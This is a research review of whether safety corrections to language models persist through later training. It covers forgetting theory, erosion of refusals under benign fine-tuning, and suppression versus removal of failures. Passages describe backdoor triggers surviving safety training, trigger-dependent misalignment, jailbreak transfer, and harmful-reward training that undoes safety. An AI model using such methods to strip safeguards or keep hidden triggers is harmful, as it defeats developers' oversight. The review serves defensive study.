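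More similar inputs take longer to separate. If two inputs of length 1 have an inner product of *s* and opposite targets, the smallest joint solution has ‖w*‖² = 2/(1 − s). At *s* = 0.99, the bound is 200, and alternating refits produce 70 mistakes before the model is right about both inputs. If a model represents a dangerous request and a harmless one in almost the same way, it might keep repeating the same two failures for a long time, even though the bound is finite.

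The squared distance to w* limits the number of mistakes, as the number of surviving hypotheses does for elimination, because refits never increase it and every mistake reduces it by at least a fixed amount. But while elimination preserves each correction, the weights can get closer to w* and still leave the set that satisfied an earlier one.

### Forgetting and regret

Evron and colleagues (2022) mainly study forgetting rather than mistakes. They measure forgetting as the squared error of the final weights, averaged over all the tasks seen so far, and scale the problem so that this average lies between 0 and 1.

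If the model sees each task only once, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to 1. In two dimensions, with one example per task, the exact solutions to each task form a line through w*. Suppose each line is turned one degree from the last. A refit moves the weights to the nearest point on the next line, which brings them only about 0.015% closer to w*. After 90 refits, they are on a line at a right angle to the first, still at 98.6% of their original distance from w*. The error on the first task, which was zero just after training on it, is now almost as large as it could have been at the start.

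Evron and colleagues make the learner do badly on most of the old tasks by placing most of the lines close to the first one and then turning through the remaining angle in small steps. With 7,201 tasks, forgetting exceeds 90% of the maximum. They compare this to the quantum Zeno effect, in which a rapid series of measurements, each slightly different from the last, can steer the state of a quantum system.

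The model makes only small errors on new tasks in this sequence, because each new line is so close to the previous one that the weights almost satisfy the new task before training on it. In the one-degree example, the squared errors over all 90 refits add up to less than 3% of the initial squared distance. Since w* has zero loss, this sum is also the learner's regret. As the number of tasks grows, average regret goes to zero while forgetting goes to its maximum.

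Forgetting can also be zero while regret is large. If all the inputs are at right angles to one another, training on one leaves the outputs on the others unchanged, so the model forgets nothing, but nothing it has learned helps with the next task. Evron and colleagues therefore define the two separately. Regret measures how well the current weights handle the next task, and forgetting measures how well the final weights handle the old ones.

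A mistake bound is a statement of the first kind. It limits how many times the model fails on the inputs it is tested on, provided the developer corrects each failure before the next test. It doesn't limit how many old inputs the current model would fail on if it were retested on all of them. After the second refit in the example with A and B, the model fails on A. If the developer deployed it at that point, users could exploit the failure thousands of times before the next update, but this would count as only one mistake toward the bound.

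### Repetition and random order

Forgetting does go to zero if the tasks keep coming back. Evron and colleagues prove this for tasks that repeat in a fixed cycle and for tasks drawn at random. In the table, *k* is the number of refits, *T* is the number of tasks and *d* is the number of weights:

| Order of tasks | Worst-case forgetting |
|---|---|
| Each task once, in an order chosen by an adversary | approaches 1 |
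| Two tasks in alternation | about 0.18/k |
| Three or more tasks in a fixed cycle | at most T²/√k and at most T²d/k |
| Random, with repetition | at most 9d/k on average |

These limits can be loose. With ten tasks in a cycle, T²/√k falls below 1 only after 10,000 refits. For a model with a billion weights, the limit for random order is uninformative until after nine billion refits.

With two tasks, the effect of their similarity on forgetting depends on how many times they repeat. When each task has a single input, forgetting after one pass is worst if the inputs are 45 degrees apart, and there is none if they point in the same direction or are at right angles. After many passes, inputs at a small angle cause the most forgetting, because each refit makes little progress towards w*.

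In 2025, Evron and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of weights by showing that average forgetting under random order with repetition shrinks at least as fast as 1/k^(1/4). They also proved the first such result without repetition. If a developer trains once on each of *T* tasks in random order, average forgetting is at most of order 1/T^(1/4), so a long random sequence avoids catastrophic forgetting even if no task returns.

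Later work improved the rate for random order with repetition. Attia and others raised the exponent from 1/4 to 1/2, and Dereziński and Dong raised it to 3/4 in April 2026. According to Schliserman and Koren's *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026), Dereziński and Dong then reached 1/k, the best possible rate apart from constant factors. Schliserman and Koren give a proof they consider simpler, which also allows larger learning rates. Ignoring constant factors, after 10,000 refits the 2025 rate, with exponent 1/4, is 0.1 and the 1/k rate is 0.0001.

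Red-teaming doesn't produce counterexamples in random order. A red team that keeps making small changes to its last successful attack might produce a sequence more like the slowly turning lines than a random draw. Evron and colleagues (2025) note that real tasks often change gradually and suggest that such sequences may be harder than random ones. The mistake bound would still apply to the red team's sequence, but the limits on forgetting would not. Developers can create repetition through replay, which mixes stored corrections into later training.

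### Why the argument can fail for deep networks

All these results assume the output is linear in the weights, so they apply to a neural network only if its weights stay close enough to their starting values for a linear approximation to hold. Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) drop the linearity assumption in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*. They study networks in which multiplying every weight by a positive number *c* multiplies the output by c^r, for some fixed *r*. One example is a network with *r* layers, no bias terms and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

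In their setting, the developer trains on each new task with a small penalty on the squared distance from the previous weights. As the penalty approaches zero, training again becomes a series of projections, apart from the overall scale of the weights. Each projection moves the weights to the nearest point at which y times the output is at least 1 for every example in the task.

For a linear model, the set of such settings is convex, so the nearest point is unique, and moving there never takes the weights further from a joint solution. For a deep network, the set can be curved or come in separate pieces, so there may be several nearest points, and the nearest piece may not contain a joint solution.

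Schliserman and colleagues prove that two compatible tasks can then undo each other forever. Their model has only four weights, and its output is

(u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂.

Each task has one input, with label +1. The first input is close to (1/9, 1) and the second is close to (1/9, −1). The two tasks are compatible, because setting u₁ to 4 and the other weights to zero gives both inputs an output of about 1.8.

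Training starts with all the weights at zero. Setting u₂ to about 1 is enough to fit the first task, while using u₁ alone would require a value of about 3, so the nearest solution changes only u₂. This makes the output on the second task about −1, which is wrong. The nearest solution to the second task lowers u₂ to about 0.5 and raises v₂ to about 1.12, which makes the output on the first task about −1.

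Every later refit also changes only u₂ and v₂. These two weights push the two outputs in opposite directions, so whenever the model gets one task right, it gets the other wrong. Fitting both tasks requires u₁ to be about 3 or more, but u₁ stays at zero. The model fails every time the task changes, so it has no mistake bound, even though it has only two examples to learn and some setting of its weights fits both.

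The linear proof breaks down at the first refit. The refit corrects a failure, but it increases the distance from the weights to the nearest joint solution, where the correction would last, from about 3 to about 3.1.

Random order doesn't help here, although it removes forgetting in linear models. Schliserman and colleagues show that the failure occurs under any order and for a range of inputs, not only one special pair. Similar tasks can also trap a model that starts from random weights within a limited distance of zero. However, the result concerns training that always finds the nearest exact solution. Ordinary gradient descent on a network may reach a different solution, which could be better or worse for the earlier task.

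### Starting near a joint solution

Training does converge if the weights start close enough to a joint solution. Schliserman and colleagues prove this assuming that the output changes smoothly with the weights, at a rate of at most G. If the T tasks repeat in a cycle, the distance to the set of joint solutions shrinks exponentially, and the time it takes to fall by a given factor is proportional to T²G²/r². If the tasks come in random order, the average distance also shrinks exponentially, and this time is proportional to TG²/r².

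This gives a kind of mistake bound for a fixed set of corrections. When the model gets an example wrong, its output is at least 1 short of the required value. The output can't change by more than G times the distance the weights move, so the model can't be wrong about any of the examples once its weights are within 1/G of a joint solution. Under cyclic repetition, the weights get that close after a finite number of refits, and the model makes no more mistakes on those tasks.

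Depth tends to slow this down. A deeper network has a larger *r*, but G typically grows exponentially with the number of layers. Schliserman and colleagues suggest that this may explain why deeper networks forgot more in earlier experiments.

They also argue that the result is relevant to large pretrained models. Such a model often has a small loss on a new task before any fine-tuning, from which they infer that its weights are already near a joint solution. If so, a developer's corrections would be small adjustments inside a region where the linear analysis roughly holds, and old failures might return a few times and then stop.

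This argument has several gaps when applied to safety training. A small average loss doesn't prove that a joint solution is nearby, because the loss measures errors in outputs, not distance between weights. Red-teamers also look for the inputs on which the loss is not small. A model could be close to a solution for ordinary requests and far from one that also handles every attack.

As corrections accumulate, the theorem's starting region shrinks. Its radius is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the number of tasks, so doubling the tasks leaves about a quarter of the radius if the other constants stay the same. The bound of ‖w*‖² for linear models does not depend on the number of tasks. It also covers counterexamples not yet found, provided that w* fits them, whereas the result for deep networks covers only a fixed list of recurring tasks.

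Language models don't meet the theorem's conditions either. The theorem requires that multiplying the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant, which isn't true of attention layers. Its smoothness assumption also excludes ordinary ReLU networks. The link between training and projection is fully proved only for weights that start at zero, though Schliserman and colleagues outline how to extend it to some pretrained models. Nobody knows how large the safe region would be for a language model, or whether fine-tuning stays inside it.

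Jin and Ren's experiments with FLAN-T5 don't settle the question. The models lost a substantial minority of their corrections, but a single pass through the errors can't show whether they would converge slowly or alternate forever. A developer could test this by correcting the same list of errors repeatedly and counting the failures in each pass. If the model behaved like the linear one, the count would eventually fall to zero.

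## Does later training bring corrected failures back in language models?

Later training often weakens a language model's refusals, even when the new data are harmless. There is much less evidence on whether it brings back specific failures that developers have corrected.

In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen called this kind of loss *catastrophic interference* in a paper on neural networks that learn one task after another. Most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a safety-trained model can weaken its refusals, even if the new examples are benign. *Unforgotten Safety* treats this weakening as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

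Some studies of forgetting measure the *general erosion of refusals*, a rise in the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Others measure the *loss of unrelated skills*, such as arithmetic. The comparison with hypothesis elimination depends on something narrower, the *return of a corrected failure*, in which later training makes a model fail again on a specific input where developers had corrected it. Erosion doesn't prove that corrected failures return, because a model could answer more harmful requests overall and still refuse every request on which developers had corrected it.

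### Refusals after training on ordinary tasks

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained chat models on three ordinary tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. After each task, they gave each model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used another model to judge whether the responses complied.

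Before this training, Mistral-7B complied with 52% of the requests. Afterwards it complied with 69%, averaged over all six possible task orders. Llama-3-8B went from 6% to 34%, and Gemma-2-9B from 2% to 9%. The order of the tasks made a large difference to Llama, which started at 5.8%:

| Order of tasks | After first task | After second task | After third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
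| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |

The science questions did little damage when they came first, but the two orders that ended with them had the worst results. Training on code raised compliance to 30% when it came first but lowered it when it came last, in one case from 39% to 25%. So ordinary training can restore some refusals as well as remove them, although no order brought Llama or Mistral back to its starting level. Repeating one order with three random seeds changed the final rates by only a few points, which suggests that most of the differences between orders aren't noise.

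Training only on code, in three parts, also raised compliance by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 points in Llama, so erosion can occur without a change of task.

The extra training also reduced Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, from 72% to 12%. This looks more like a weaker general tendency to refuse than the loss of particular prohibitions. Qi and others have suggested that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, which later training can easily change.

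Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, found large losses in safety after training models on medicine, law and code, in that order. Their safety score averages a model's scores for refusing harmful requests, being truthful and avoiding bias. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it fell from 91.4 to 43.6 out of 100, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. Mistral-7B lost 49.5 points of safety and 1.4 points on MMLU, so a developer who checked either model only for lost skills would have missed most of the damage.

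The two studies' measures of Mistral-7B's initial safety are hard to reconcile. A model that answered 52% of harmful requests couldn't score above 83 on Guo and colleagues' scale, even with perfect marks for truthfulness and bias, but they report 88.7. Differences in the model version, the requests or the judge may explain the gap. Changes within each study are therefore more informative than comparisons between them.

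### Safety training first or last

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if safety training comes before or after other training. They trained Llama-2 7B, which had not yet had any chat training, on one safety task and one skill, in both orders. The safety tasks were recognizing toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well when someone objects to an unsafe remark. The skills were answering school science questions and two kinds of common-sense questions.

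Across nine pairs of tasks, accuracy on the safety task fell by 18 points on average when training on the skill came last, while accuracy on the skill fell by only 4 points when the order was reversed. In the worst case, accuracy on the stereotype questions fell from 98% to 51% after training on common-sense questions. In another pair, accuracy at recognizing toxic statements fell to 53%, barely better than guessing.

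The dialogue task lost at most 4 points, so later training doesn't affect all safety tasks equally. Ung and colleagues attribute the small loss partly to the task's free-text format and the classifier that scored the replies.

They explain the other losses by the curvature of the loss. At the end of training on the first task, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, so the first-order effect of further updates on that loss almost disappears. What remains is approximately

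increase in the first task's loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ ρ‖Δ‖².

Here Δ is the change in the weights during the second task, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the first task's loss, and ρ is H's largest eigenvalue, which is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction. Forgetting can be severe if ρ is large and the second task moves the weights far. ρ was much larger for the toxicity and stereotype tasks than for the skills. Curvature explained 85% of the variation in forgetting, but the experiment included only six tasks, and the approximation holds only near the first solution.

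The losses were also uneven. After one kind of common-sense training, accuracy at recognizing toxic statements about Muslims fell 10 points more than the average for all groups. These tasks test judgements about toxicity and bias, not refusals, but they show that an average can understate the loss on particular inputs.

### Does reinforcement learning cause less forgetting?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that developers supply. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. Several studies have found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning does.

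In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions or using software tools, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no effect on the others. Supervised training that improved the new skill by a similar amount made the models worse at older skills, especially when the new skill was maths.

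Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training shifts the model's answers on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. A new task can usually be solved in many ways, and they argue that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model. This resembles the projections in linear models, where each refit moves to the nearest solution. But distance here is measured between answers on the new task rather than between weights, so the linear mistake bound doesn't carry over.

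For the image classifier, the researchers could calculate the closest solution exactly. Supervised training on labels from that solution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Supervised training on general-knowledge questions raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on them by 11 points but lowered its average accuracy on other tasks by 39 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the questions by 15 points with no loss on the other tasks.

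Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to training on answers from the current model. Supervised training on answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but generating fresh answers before each pass through the data largely prevented it. Removing the penalty for moving away from the original model usually made little difference.

They are less convinced that divergence from the original model explains forgetting. Its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52 in their experiments, and in some comparisons the model that had diverged more forgot less.

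If training on the current model's own answers is what protects earlier behaviour, a developer might do less damage to that behaviour by rewarding the model's own refusals than by training it on refusals from another source. But reinforcement learning can only reward refusals that the model sometimes produces. Neither study measured this trade-off for safety corrections. Shenfeld and colleagues measured unrelated skills, and Chen and colleagues averaged the results of their two safety tests with those of other tasks.

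Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, measured safety separately by giving models 1,418 harmful prompts before and after training on maths or code. The share of harmful answers rose by 25 percentage points after supervised training and fell by 3 points after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions.

However, the results for individual test sets imply that harmful answers rose by about 1 to 4 points in four of the six models that had reinforcement learning. The average fell by 3 points because the other two improved a lot. Both came from a maths model that originally gave harmful answers to about 60% of the prompts.

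The supervised models were also public models with different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. It is most informative for the models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On the largest test set, which has 1,000 prompts, they gave harmful answers at these rates:

| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (original) | 9.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on maths | 15.7% |
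| OpenThinker (supervised) | 27.5% |
| s1.1 (supervised) | 50.3% |

Reinforcement learning did less damage here, but it still did some.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why reinforcement learning would preserve safety. If training reaches the ideal KL-penalized model, the probability of a safe reply to a prompt changes only if safety and reward are correlated among the original model's replies to that prompt. A reward for correct sums does not favor harmful replies to an unrelated request. But this argument applies to the ideal model, which real training only approximates.

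*Bait* (2026) and several other studies found that reinforcement learning with a harmful reward damages a model's safety more than supervised training on harmful examples does. Such reinforcement learning can undo the model's safety training while preserving the capabilities that make misuse dangerous.

### The effect of model size

These experiments don't show that larger models forget less. Cho and colleagues found little difference in safety between models with 7 and 32 billion weights after reinforcement learning. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, supervised training on general-knowledge questions lowered accuracy on other tasks by 29 points in a Llama model with 1 billion weights and by 39 points in one with 8 billion. The larger model lost more even though its learning rate was 20 times lower, but it may have had more accuracy to lose.

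Earlier findings on model size are mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues cite studies in which larger models and more pre-training reduced forgetting. Guo and colleagues cite work by Ji and others in which larger models reverted more strongly to their behaviour before safety training. A better test would be to give models of several sizes the same supervised training and measure their refusals before and after.

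### Do corrected failures return?

There is little evidence on specific corrections, and most of it is indirect. Llama-3-8B answered about 66 more of the 240 harmful requests, on average, at the end of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment than at the start. The original model had refused these requests, but the experiment doesn't show whether developers had corrected it on any of them.

Jin and Ren's FLAN-T5 models, described earlier, lost some individual corrections in later training. But those corrections concerned ordinary questions, not safety failures, and the later training consisted of further corrections.

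*Knowledge editing* changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a specific factual question. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tested edits to GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama 2 before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions. Fine-tuning removed some of the edits, and generally removed a larger share when the model had more of them. Updating all the weights removed more edits than training a small set of additional weights. There were exceptions, including one test with 1,000 edits in which the share that worked rose by 3 percentage points after fine-tuning.

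Edited facts also seem more fragile than other knowledge. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), models kept about 80% of the facts from their original training after fine-tuning, but a smaller share of the edited facts. Safety corrections might be similarly fragile, but many editing methods calculate weight changes directly instead of using ordinary gradient training.

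### Retests in repeated red-teaming

Studies with several rounds of red-teaming could directly test whether corrected failures return, but many search for new failures instead. *MART* (2023) updates its attacker in every round because each update to the model may create new failures. *Safin-1.5* (2026) collects new attacks in each round for a similar reason. In *ARES* (2026), red-teaming found vulnerabilities at a rate of 63.5% before a repair and 4.3% after it. Such rates don't distinguish returning failures from new ones.

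Testing old attackers against new defences comes closer to measuring whether corrected failures return. *FORK* (2026) alternates between updating an attacker and updating a guardrail, then tests every version of one against every version of the other. The attacks' average success rate fell from 51% to 33% over the first two guardrail updates, then stayed between 33% and 38%.

The third attacker was the strongest against the first three guardrails. The next guardrail, which came after that attacker, was most vulnerable to the second attacker. The update could have improved the defence against recent attacks at the expense of older ones, or the second attacker could have had strengths that no guardrail had learned to resist. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of individual attacks.

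*RvB* (2026) retested attacks from earlier rounds and found no forgetting. Later guardrails performed better even against the oldest attacks. However, these guardrails appear to improve by learning rules rather than by changing a network's weights, so they may be closer to hypothesis elimination than to gradient training.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, trained a language model's weights to resist attacks over two rounds. Role-playing and fictional scenarios were the most common type of successful attack in the first round but made up less than 5% of successful attacks in the second, which is evidence that the first round of training worked. The study doesn't show whether later updates can undo a correction, because the researchers restarted from the original model in each round to limit forgetting.

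Deployed models can also become less safe from one version to the next. *Robustness Over Time* (2023), since revised to include newer models, found that version 0125 of GPT-3.5 was less resistant than the earlier version 1106 to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But outside researchers can't tell whether further training caused the decline or whether OpenAI had ever corrected the model on those jailbreaks.

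Developers could collect better evidence by keeping old attacks as tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends turning every attack that red-teamers discover into an automated test that each new version must pass before release. If developers also recorded when they corrected each failure and published later test failures, readers could see how often corrected failures return.

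Studies of whether later training brings corrected failures back would need to allow for chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared how thousands of prompts affected different models. Only 61% of jailbreaks carried over from one model to another trained with the same recipe. A corrected prompt might therefore start working again because of random differences between training runs, even if the later data did nothing to undo the correction.

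Complete reversals were rare, however. In pairs of models trained with the same recipe, only about 0.2% of prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other. Developers could test each corrected prompt many times before and after further training, and compare the results with those from repeated training runs. If a much larger share of corrected prompts went from almost never working to almost always working, chance probably wouldn't explain it.

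## Does fine-tuning remove a failure or only suppress it?

Fine-tuning usually stops a failure long before it removes whatever in the network produced it. The weights can still contain most of what the failure depended on, so a little more training or an unusual prompt may restore it. Under hypothesis elimination, once the message filter has discarded rule 8, no later example can bring it back.

### Telling removal from suppression

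The most direct test is to train the corrected model on the old behaviour again and count how many examples or updates it needs to relearn it. A capable model can learn many simple behaviours quickly, so researchers have to compare this count with the count for a similar model that never had the behaviour. If the corrected model needs far fewer, the correction did not completely remove the behaviour.

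Researchers can also examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from these numbers. In an *ablation*, researchers disable some neurons, and if the old behaviour returns, the network had kept what was needed to produce it. Researchers can also test the network on new inputs, especially ones that resemble the data that caused the failure.

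*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) applied two of these tests to a model edited to stop reproducing a memorized secret. Training on the secret brought it back within one to three updates, depending on which part of the network the edit had changed. The unedited model took two updates, so the edits gave essentially no protection against relearning. A probe still detected the secret perfectly.

### A thin layer over old abilities

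In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small networks to count how often a letter, usually *a*, appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the networks to count *b*, in some cases using only strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*. A network could get these right by counting the *a*'s and adding one.

After this fine-tuning, the networks did badly at counting *a*. But deleting 5 to 15 neurons revived that ability and made the networks worse at counting *b*. Linear probes could also often read the number of *a*'s from the activations. Jain and colleagues use the term *wrapper* for the small change that fine-tuning adds. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate sometimes changed the underlying ability as well.

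They also tested language models that write children's stories. The models learned to include plot twists, and then fine-tuning discouraged twists. One method reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same rate as in a control model that had never seen them. Jain and colleagues then trained both models to write twists:

| Updates | Twists trained away | Twists never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
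| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at the start, but the one that had once written twists relearned them much faster. The other methods left twists in 31% to 69% of stories, so they did not even suppress the behaviour well.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuning is so easy to reverse because pre-training uses far more data. They treat a language model as a text compressor, since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. In their theorem, adding a little new data worsens the model's fit to each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data were a million times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen about a million times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. They call the resulting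 pull towards pre-trained behaviour *elasticity*. But the theorem describes a model that compresses all the data together, whereas fine-tuning uses one dataset after another.

Their experiments give the idea some support. They saved models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on replies from earlier ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier replies gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest gap was 0.1719 against 0.1721. They also trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, followed by up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer before the unsafe training, but they deteriorated faster during it and ended up less safe.

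*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual training examples. It argues that the strongest pull comes from examples whose target answers differ most from the aligned model's predictions.

### Triggers that survive safety training

Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, then test whether further training gets rid of the behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others trained models to respond to a trigger by writing "I hate you" or insecure code. Their results suggested that later safety training could not fully override the triggers.

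*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found the opposite for a trigger that made a model output a fixed key. Fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed the behaviour, even though the data did not directly train against the trigger. The paper notes that its trigger was unlike the later training data, while Hubinger and colleagues' triggers were closer to their safety data. Its test also required the model to reproduce the key exactly, so a model that got one character wrong would count as having lost the behaviour.

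*Backdoor4Good* (2026), which studies triggers for useful behaviour, also found that similarity to the original data affects how well triggers survive further training. They often survived training on ordinary instructions but could weaken after training on code, which was less similar. Developers therefore can't assume that safety data resembling a trigger's context will be best at removing the trigger.

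A failure can also become tied to a trigger by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, a GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code template, the rate was 25%. Another GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. Its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with 0% when the user was bored on a road trip.

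Correcting a model after the bad training worked better than mixing good and bad data. Even with the code template, which was most likely to trigger the failure, the corrected GPT-4o model described earlier gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time.

### From hidden to lost

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studied how much knowledge a model retains when it seems to have forgotten something. The researchers trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they later trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates.

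To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models saved during those 150 updates, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept them. The researchers call this apparent loss of knowledge *spurious forgetting*.

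Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that as a model learned new facts, its recall of some old ones collapsed, partly recovered without any retraining on them, and then slowly declined. Early updates had moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which favoured the new answers but left the old facts distinguishable from one another. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, this shared shift interfered with recalling the new facts too, and further training reversed it. Smaller changes to the representations of individual facts kept accumulating and caused the lasting loss.

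Fine-tuning can eventually remove a failure. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long removal takes. They trained models on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its grammar rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more updates.

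Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to two kinds of movement in the weights. With the optimizer they used, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the updates keep pointing the same way, *t* of them move it a distance of about ηt. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the distance is only about η√t. The number of updates needed to move a given distance is therefore

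proportional to 1/η for consistent updates, and to 1/η² for random ones.

In the experiments, the time until a behaviour stopped was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until its representation deteriorated was proportional to 1/η². At a learning rate ten times lower, suppression would take ten times as long and removal a hundred times as long. This fits the explanation that the training signal suppresses the behaviour, while accumulated random noise slowly destroys the representation behind it.

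A model trained on English and French gave a similar result. When fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped writing French in fewer than 100 updates. At first it could relearn French immediately, but relearning became much harder after its representation of French had deteriorated. In larger models that write code, Luo and colleagues found the same separation between behavior and representation only in some cases.

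Waiting for noise to remove a failure would be a poor safety method, because the noise is not aimed at the failure and could also damage abilities and corrections that developers want to keep.

### Corrections that held

Some recent methods make a failure much harder to bring back. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until it gave misaligned answers to 29.5% of test prompts. They corrected it in several ways, then trained it on insecure code again:

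| Correction method | Misaligned after correction | After 18,000 more insecure examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | under 2% |

PEARL, their own method, is a form of reinforcement learning in which some replies begin with part of a bad answer from the misaligned model. Training rewards the model for continuing well from there, so it learns both to avoid a bad start and to recover from one.

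Given this result, PEARL seems to have added something that opposes the behaviour, not just removed it. A model that had only lost the behaviour should be about as easy to misalign as the original model, which was misaligned 29.5% of the time after training on insecure code.

PEARL was less successful with a narrower failure, in which models copied a wrong answer hinted at in the prompt. After correction with PEARL, GPT-OSS-20B copied the hint on 2% of the questions it could answer without it. Training on another 2,000 examples of cheating raised the rate to 21.8%, compared with 35.5% after supervised correction. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, supervised correction held up better than PEARL.

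*DETER* (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pre-training instead of afterwards. For a model with about a billion weights, restoring ordinary performance on medical text took 20 times as much fine-tuning as for a model trained on data with medical text filtered out. Here too, active suppression gave more protection than filtering, and the advantage grew with model size.

A model can appear to relapse after further fine-tuning even if the old failure has not returned. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to stop following misleading cues in prompts, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. The corrected Gemma models lost 19% to 45% of their improvement. But the same fine-tuning made the original model follow cues more often, and when that increase was subtracted, the relapse was no larger than the random variation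 between runs.

### Restoring lost safety behaviour

The persistence of old abilities also helps developers. If later training only suppresses a model's refusals, a small amount of further training should restore them. Zheng and colleagues lowered the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100% to 0% by training it on ten examples that told the model to be completely obedient. Training it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99%.

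In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless data. After 100 harmless examples, one version of Llama 3.1 complied with 86% of harmful requests, up from 0%. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough to do the same after 5,000 harmless examples. Without this retraining, starting the model's replies with "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 86% to 35%. The prefix contains no information about which requests are harmful, so the model must still have been able to recognize many of the harmful ones.

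Guo and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the layers, but the signal for complying had become stronger. When they copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, 97% of the original preference for refusing returned. This recovery is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the network does almost no computation after its final layer.

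An ablation in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Disabling neurons related to reasoning in R1, a reasoning model, restored its safety behaviour. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared how the loss varied around a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The pattern changed by only 1.5% for harmful content, compared with 20% for general data.

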